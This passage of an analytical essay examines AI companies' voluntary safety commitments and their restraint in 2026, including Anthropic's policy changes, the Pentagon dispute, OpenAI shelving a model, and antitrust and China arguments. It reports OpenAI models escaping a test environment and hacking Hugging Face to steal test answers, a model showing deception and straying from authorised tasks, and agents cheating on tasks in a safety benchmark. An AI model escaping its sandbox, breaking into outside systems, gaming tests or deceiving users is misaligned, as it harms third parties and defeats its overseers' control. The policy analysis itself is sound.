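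The old policy did constrain Anthropic at a lower level, however. The company had to develop better ways of blocking requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and it credits the RSP with making this a priority. It did so at what it calls reasonable cost. Anthropic kept the promise while it was affordable and dropped it before the expensive part, as one would expect when a company can rewrite its own limit.

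Karnofsky replies that the RSP always warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. This is true of the second version but overstates the warning in the first. The 2023 exception covered a "clearly bad actor" about to cause a catastrophe, not an ordinary competitor with weak safeguards. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement written for the British government, Anthropic also said it was "unilaterally adopting" the policy and called the commitment to pause perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. People who took that commitment as a firm promise were reading it much as Anthropic had presented it.

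Critics also fear a race to the bottom, in which other companies weaken their policies because Anthropic did. Williams and Freund share this worry, especially about companies that might drop their promises to pause without publishing anything like Anthropic's risk reports. OpenAI has shown little sign of this so far. OpenAI (2026) said in May that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, and it acted on the framework in August. This evidence covers only one company over a few months, and OpenAI's next framework could be weaker.

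Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy at first but came to see it more favourably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they think an honest policy is better than a promise the company won't keep. This is a good argument for admitting that the old promise was unrealistic, but a weaker one for making the replacement so loose. They suggest several firmer promises that would have burdened Anthropic little, such as a minimum level of spending on its safety goals.

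### Do companies keep their voluntary promises?

The best-known study of compliance examines the commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023, which included testing models for dangers before release, protecting models from theft, and helping people identify AI-generated content. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) uses a detailed scoring system to grade 16 companies' public disclosures against eight of these commitments. The average score was 53 per cent, and OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent.

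Companies scored lowest on protecting their models' weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a model. The average score was 17 per cent, and 11 of the 16 companies got zero. But a company with excellent security could score zero if it didn't disclose its measures, and companies have good reasons not to describe their security in detail. The scores therefore measure how well outsiders can confirm that companies kept their promises, which may be quite different from how well the companies kept them. None of the promises required a company to slow down if its rivals did not, so even a perfect score would have been little evidence of whether a safety limit can last when it puts a company at a disadvantage.

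*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the policies of 12 companies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that combined the best practices found in the 12 policies would have scored 52 per cent. One of the most common weaknesses was that companies didn't say which capabilities would make them pause development, which makes it hard to tell whether a company has broken a promise to pause.

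In October 2024, after a year under its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic reviewed its compliance and reported four lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk. It also extended the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that the shorter one encouraged rushed work. That argument may well be right, but the change shows how easily a company can respond to a missed requirement by relaxing it. Anthropic has since promised yearly reviews by an outside party, which will check whether it followed its main procedures but not whether its models were safe.

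Laws are starting to require some safety practices that were voluntary. A California law that took effect in January 2026 makes the largest AI developers publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Such a fine would not deter a company that could gain hundreds of millions of dollars from an early release, though the bad publicity might. Anthropic and OpenAI have written separate documents to comply with the new laws. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains that the Preparedness Framework will continue to cover practices that go beyond legal requirements. Breaking one of those promises might therefore have no legal consequences.

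The White House accord of September 2026 could produce better evidence than the 2023 commitments did, because it provides for audits. Auditors can examine security measures that a company doesn't want to publish, which would address the main weakness in the study by Wang and colleagues. But the accord sets no limit on speed, so auditors won't learn whether a company would slow down while a rival kept going.

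## What happened when AI companies held back in 2026

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each gave up an opportunity that rivals were free to take. Anthropic lost a military contract because it would not lift two limits on the use of its models. OpenAI shelved a model shortly before its planned release. In the autumn, while leaders across the industry called for a slowdown, Anthropic also postponed training its next model.

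### Anthropic's limits on military use

Before the dispute, the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, used Anthropic's Claude models widely. The uses included intelligence analysis and simulation, according to *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for this work, but its contracts still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

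In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a summary of a later court opinion, reports that Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him three days to accept the new wording. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, it lost its contract and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) put the value of the deal at up to $200 million. Anthropic had little bargaining power because the Pentagon could turn to a rival.

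OpenAI said it had the same two red lines as Anthropic and promised to run its models only in the cloud, with its own safety filters, partly to keep them out of autonomous weapons. But its contract allows the Pentagon to use them for "all lawful purposes", and Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* argued that its assurance about domestic surveillance appeared "misleading at best". If OpenAI's controls work as described, the military gained little freedom by changing suppliers. If they don't, the military may now do with OpenAI's models what Anthropic refused to allow, and Anthropic's refusal did little to reduce the risk.

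The Pentagon also punished Anthropic for refusing. On 3 March, Hegseth formally declared Claude a "supply chain risk", and the department then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Anthropic's chief executive assured customers that the vast majority of them were unaffected (Amodei, *Where things stand with the Department of War*, 2026). In court, however, the company said the designation had cost it billions of dollars in lost business (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic had a reason to play down the damage when addressing customers and to stress it in court, so the true cost is hard to judge.

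Consumers rewarded the refusal, at least briefly. Claude became the most downloaded app in the United States on 28 February, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026). Lee (2026) calculated in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* that Americans uninstalled ChatGPT almost four times as often that day as the day before. But these figures cover a single weekend, and a download brings in revenue only if the user later pays. Some users may also have been protesting OpenAI's deal more than supporting Anthropic's limits.

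Courts have disagreed about whether the government may punish a supplier in this way. After two early rulings, Anthropic could keep working with civilian agencies but not with the Pentagon, MeriTalk reported. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one of two designations and found the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company. She noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after calling it a danger, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

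On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which rests on a different law. The majority accepted that Anthropic probably had good intentions, but held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson warned in dissent that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same designation. If she is right, the ruling discourages rivals from copying Anthropic's limits, whatever their customers think of those limits.

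On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the court would probably agree. Anthropic had kept its limits for about nine months after the ultimatum and remained viable. In November, it raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record.

### OpenAI's shelved model

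OpenAI held back after a serious failure of its own. In July, it disclosed that its models, including an unreleased research prototype, had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it had deactivated the prototype and cut off researchers' access. OpenAI had never planned to sell the prototype, so it lost no sales by deactivating it, though doing so may have slowed research.

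Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause model training that summer, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. This may be the August pause described earlier, which came after a model reached the "Critical" level, or a separate one. Either way, OpenAI interrupted some training, but the public evidence doesn't show how much progress it gave up.

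OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, is better documented. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026) reports that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, with problems including more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

OpenAI slowed only some of its work. On 29 September, the day after news of the shelving, it launched a personal assistant and other products at its developer conference. The same day, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

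Rivals kept releasing models. Google DeepMind released four in the seven weeks to 18 November (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, November 2026). One of them, Gemini 4 Carbon, took first place on 28 October in the index run by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, though only selected users could try it. These releases don't show that Google exploited OpenAI's delay, because developing a model takes months and Google must have started work on most or all of them before it could have known about the shelving. At most, it could have moved a release date forward.

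OpenAI caught up in November, when it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. By 18 November, Artificial Analysis ranked the new model above Google's latest. The replacement therefore came at most seven weeks after the planned October release. OpenAI has not published an estimate of the sales it lost.

The new model also did well on at least one outside safety test. The security company Gray Swan, in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026), measured how often AI agents cheat on tasks in 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, compared with 4.1 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 8.0 per cent for Gemini 4 Neon. Outsiders can't run the same test on the shelved model, so they can't tell how much the extra weeks improved OpenAI's models.

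OpenAI kept to its limit, but that was easier than keeping a promise to stop whenever rivals are reckless. A model that deceives its users and strays from its task is a worse product, and another break-in would have hurt OpenAI badly. Similarly, the robots in the touchdown game lost little by giving up risky moves, because a fall would have lost them the game anyway.

### Calls for a slowdown

None of the first calls for a slowdown in 2026 proposed that a company hold back alone. In June, Anthropic called for a coordinated way to pause AI development. It conceded that a pause by one company would mostly hand the lead to others, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. OpenAI also wanted governments to set the rules. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes its view that decisions about the pace of AI "should not be left to any one lab".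 The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* that he doubted Anthropic's call was genuine and thought its CEO, Dario Amodei, wanted to keep going at full speed.

On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta were among those who signed it. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow AI development, but they did not ask any company to slow down yet. They thought competitive pressure was too strong for one company to slow down alone.

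In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei gave two reasons for going further. AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face break-in suggested what a group of more capable agents might do. He thought a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control. Today's models can be studied for these problems, so he thought an extra year or two would be much more useful now.

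Amodei proposed three steps but committed Anthropic to only the first, which was to let evaluators work inside the company. The second was for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and the third was for their governments to seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic therefore acted alone on openness, but its proposed limits on speed depended on agreement with others.

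Other leaders responded within hours. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, wrote that "Dario is right". Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier AI development, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) also reports that David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Altman said OpenAI would follow Anthropic in admitting evaluators.

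The White House accord of 29 September turned some of this agreement into a written promise. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia agreed to four layers of oversight: internal controls, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord created no legal duties and set no limit on speed. President Trump called it "morally binding", and Amodei called it "a start".

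Two months later, in his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, for its next model. The company had moved the start from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied by then. It also planned an experimental 14-day wait between training any model that advances the frontier and using that model in research to make later models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

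| Announcement | Done by early December | Still a plan or a request |
|---|---|---|
| **Staff statement, July** | Nothing beyond the statement | Tools for slowing the whole industry |
| **Amodei's first essay, September** | Anthropic admitted outside evaluators | Joint limits on speed, agreement with China |
| **White House accord, September** | Six companies signed | Proof that all six have the promised controls |
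| **Amodei's second essay, November** | Anthropic delayed pretraining | The 14-day wait, new laws |

Anthropic's pretraining delay is a real one-sided constraint if the company would otherwise have started in November, but outsiders can't easily check this. One reader replying to *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic might have finished one round of pretraining and moved its computers to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another thought the company was making a genuine sacrifice, because it was also moving researchers from capabilities to safety. Embedded evaluators could settle this by comparing the delay with the company's earlier plans.

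The six-week delay is also small compared with Anthropic's recent speed-up. METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). At that rate, even if all progress stopped for six weeks, Anthropic would make about 77 per cent more progress over a year than it had at the old pace. But its rivals are rarely more than a few months behind, so six weeks could still be a large part of its lead.

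The 14-day wait could matter more if AI development speeds up further. If a new model takes 60 days to develop, adding 14 days slows the pace by at most 19 per cent, and by less if researchers keep working with the previous model. If development took only 14 days, the wait could halve the pace. The wait would restrain a company most during the runaway acceleration that Amodei fears, when the company would also be most tempted to drop it.

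Investors did not seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement. But the company had been public for less than two weeks, and a one-day price change can have many causes. Some investors may have expected the laws Amodei proposed to help Anthropic.

### Why companies can't simply agree to slow down

A company that slows down alone may fall behind, so it would prefer its rivals to make the same promise. But US antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, because such agreements usually harm customers. In the earlier example of two firms choosing quantities, each produced 4 units and earned 16. If both agreed to produce 3, each would earn 18, and their customers would pay more. An agreement to delay AI models could have a similar effect, even if the companies cared only about safety.

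*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (Associated Press, September 2026) reports that chatbot subscribers sued the four companies on 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay, alleging that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. Companies can generally act alike legally if each decides for itself, so the subscribers would normally have to prove that the leaders had made an agreement.

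Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman thought companies could start safety work without one. Each position is reasonable for a different kind of cooperation. Two companies can each improve their tests, or share a method for catching deceptive models, without agreeing to release fewer models. An agreement to slow down is much closer to what antitrust law forbids, and Amodei acknowledged that some useful coordination would need government support.

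Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could clarify which safety talks are likely to be lawful, while an exemption might also protect companies that used safety as an excuse to keep prices high. But guidance might not be enough to make it legally safe for companies to agree to limit the pace of AI development. A law that imposed the same limit on every company would avoid this problem because the companies would not need an agreement.

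The legal risk also makes conditional restraint harder. Anthropic can announce a six-week delay by itself. But if it offered to extend the delay provided OpenAI did the same, and OpenAI accepted, that could look like an agreement to limit output.

### The argument about China

An American law would not bind Chinese developers, and Berkowitz saw no comparable call for restraint in China. Sacks and others in Silicon Valley argued that an American slowdown would let Chinese companies catch up.

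Amodei accepts part of this argument. He wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead, because otherwise Chinese projects would overtake them. He puts that lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. A six-week delay would use up between 12 and 23 per cent of that lead, so the United States could delay once and stay ahead, but it could not delay every new model unless it also lengthened its lead, which Amodei wants to do with tighter controls on chip exports. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the United States has room to take reasonable precautions and supports three bills on chips.

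This calculation assumes that Chinese developers would keep up their pace if American companies slowed down. They might not, if part of their progress comes from training on the outputs of American models, because they would then have less to copy. But a delay in training would not stop them from copying models already on sale. And because only a delay by the leading American company can reduce the national lead, a delay by a company that is behind would set the country back less than Amodei's calculation suggests.

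### Does restraint start a race to the top?

Amodei argues that Anthropic's restraint can spread through the same competition that usually discourages it. In his second essay, he describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He writes that those companies almost always became more interested in a practice after a few candidates had mentioned it. He thinks customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

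The year's events support parts of this. Consumers flocked to Claude after the Pentagon dispute. OpenAI claimed the same red lines within days, and in September it promised to copy Anthropic's embedded evaluators. But rivals have so far copied Anthropic most clearly where they gave up little by doing so. OpenAI's version of the red lines left it free to take the Pentagon's business, and embedded evaluators don't slow a company down much. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra two months before Amodei announced Anthropic's delay, so it can't have been responding to that delay.

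The evidence on staff comes mainly from Amodei, who has an obvious interest in it. Mowshowitz likes the practice he describes but worries that candidates may praise a safety measure because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would give other companies a false idea of what attracts staff. He also points out that Anthropic encourages both a race to improve safety and a race to build superintelligence. If even the best safety practices are inadequate, as he believes, the safety gains don't justify speeding up both races.

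Amodei admits that a leading company has more influence over its rivals but also accelerates the field. He adds that a company can still set an example from further back. This weakens the case for leading, since a company in second place might get much of the benefit while accelerating the field less. But a company too far behind to compete for staff or customers could put little pressure on its rivals.

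Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes Amodei's concern is sincere but argues that the proposals all benefit Anthropic, which was winning the race. For example, a law requiring the tests Anthropic already runs would cost its rivals more. Karpf also argues that Anthropic would revise the proposals if they got in its way, and notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the company's IPO. Altman did delay OpenAI's, saying the company had too much safety work to do, though OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors instead.

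In the race models, a leader may slow down out of self-interest, because it gains from a safer race, and this still reduces the risk. But a limit that depends on self-interest may end when circumstances change. In February, Anthropic replaced its promise to pause before the promise had become very costly, which gives Karpf's warning some weight. Its refusal to give in to the Pentagon two days later is evidence against the warning, because Anthropic kept the limits in that dispute after the government had made them costly.

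### Too many causes at once

Too much else happened in 2026 to isolate the effects of the restraint. The Hugging Face break-in frightened every company, and legislators were demanding action before the midterm elections. Musk, Altman and Hassabis might therefore have endorsed a slowdown in September even if Anthropic had made no commitments. Berkowitz suggests that the companies may have been trying to avoid stricter rules.

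The companies also chose when to hold back. Anthropic announced its training delay 11 days after its stock market debut, when it had plenty of money and one of the strongest models available. Choosing the timing can make restraint look less damaging than it would be for a company struggling to keep up, as it can in arms control. The Pentagon dispute is somewhat better evidence because Hegseth chose the deadline, but the government's punishment makes it impossible to tell how much Anthropic would have lost from competition alone.

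Rivals' release schedules would be more informative than their public statements. If Google had planned a release for December and moved it to October on learning of OpenAI's delay, that would be good evidence that it was exploiting the delay. If it had used the time for more testing, that would suggest restraint can spread. Companies keep these schedules secret, but an evaluator working inside several companies could compare their plans before and after a rival announced a delay.
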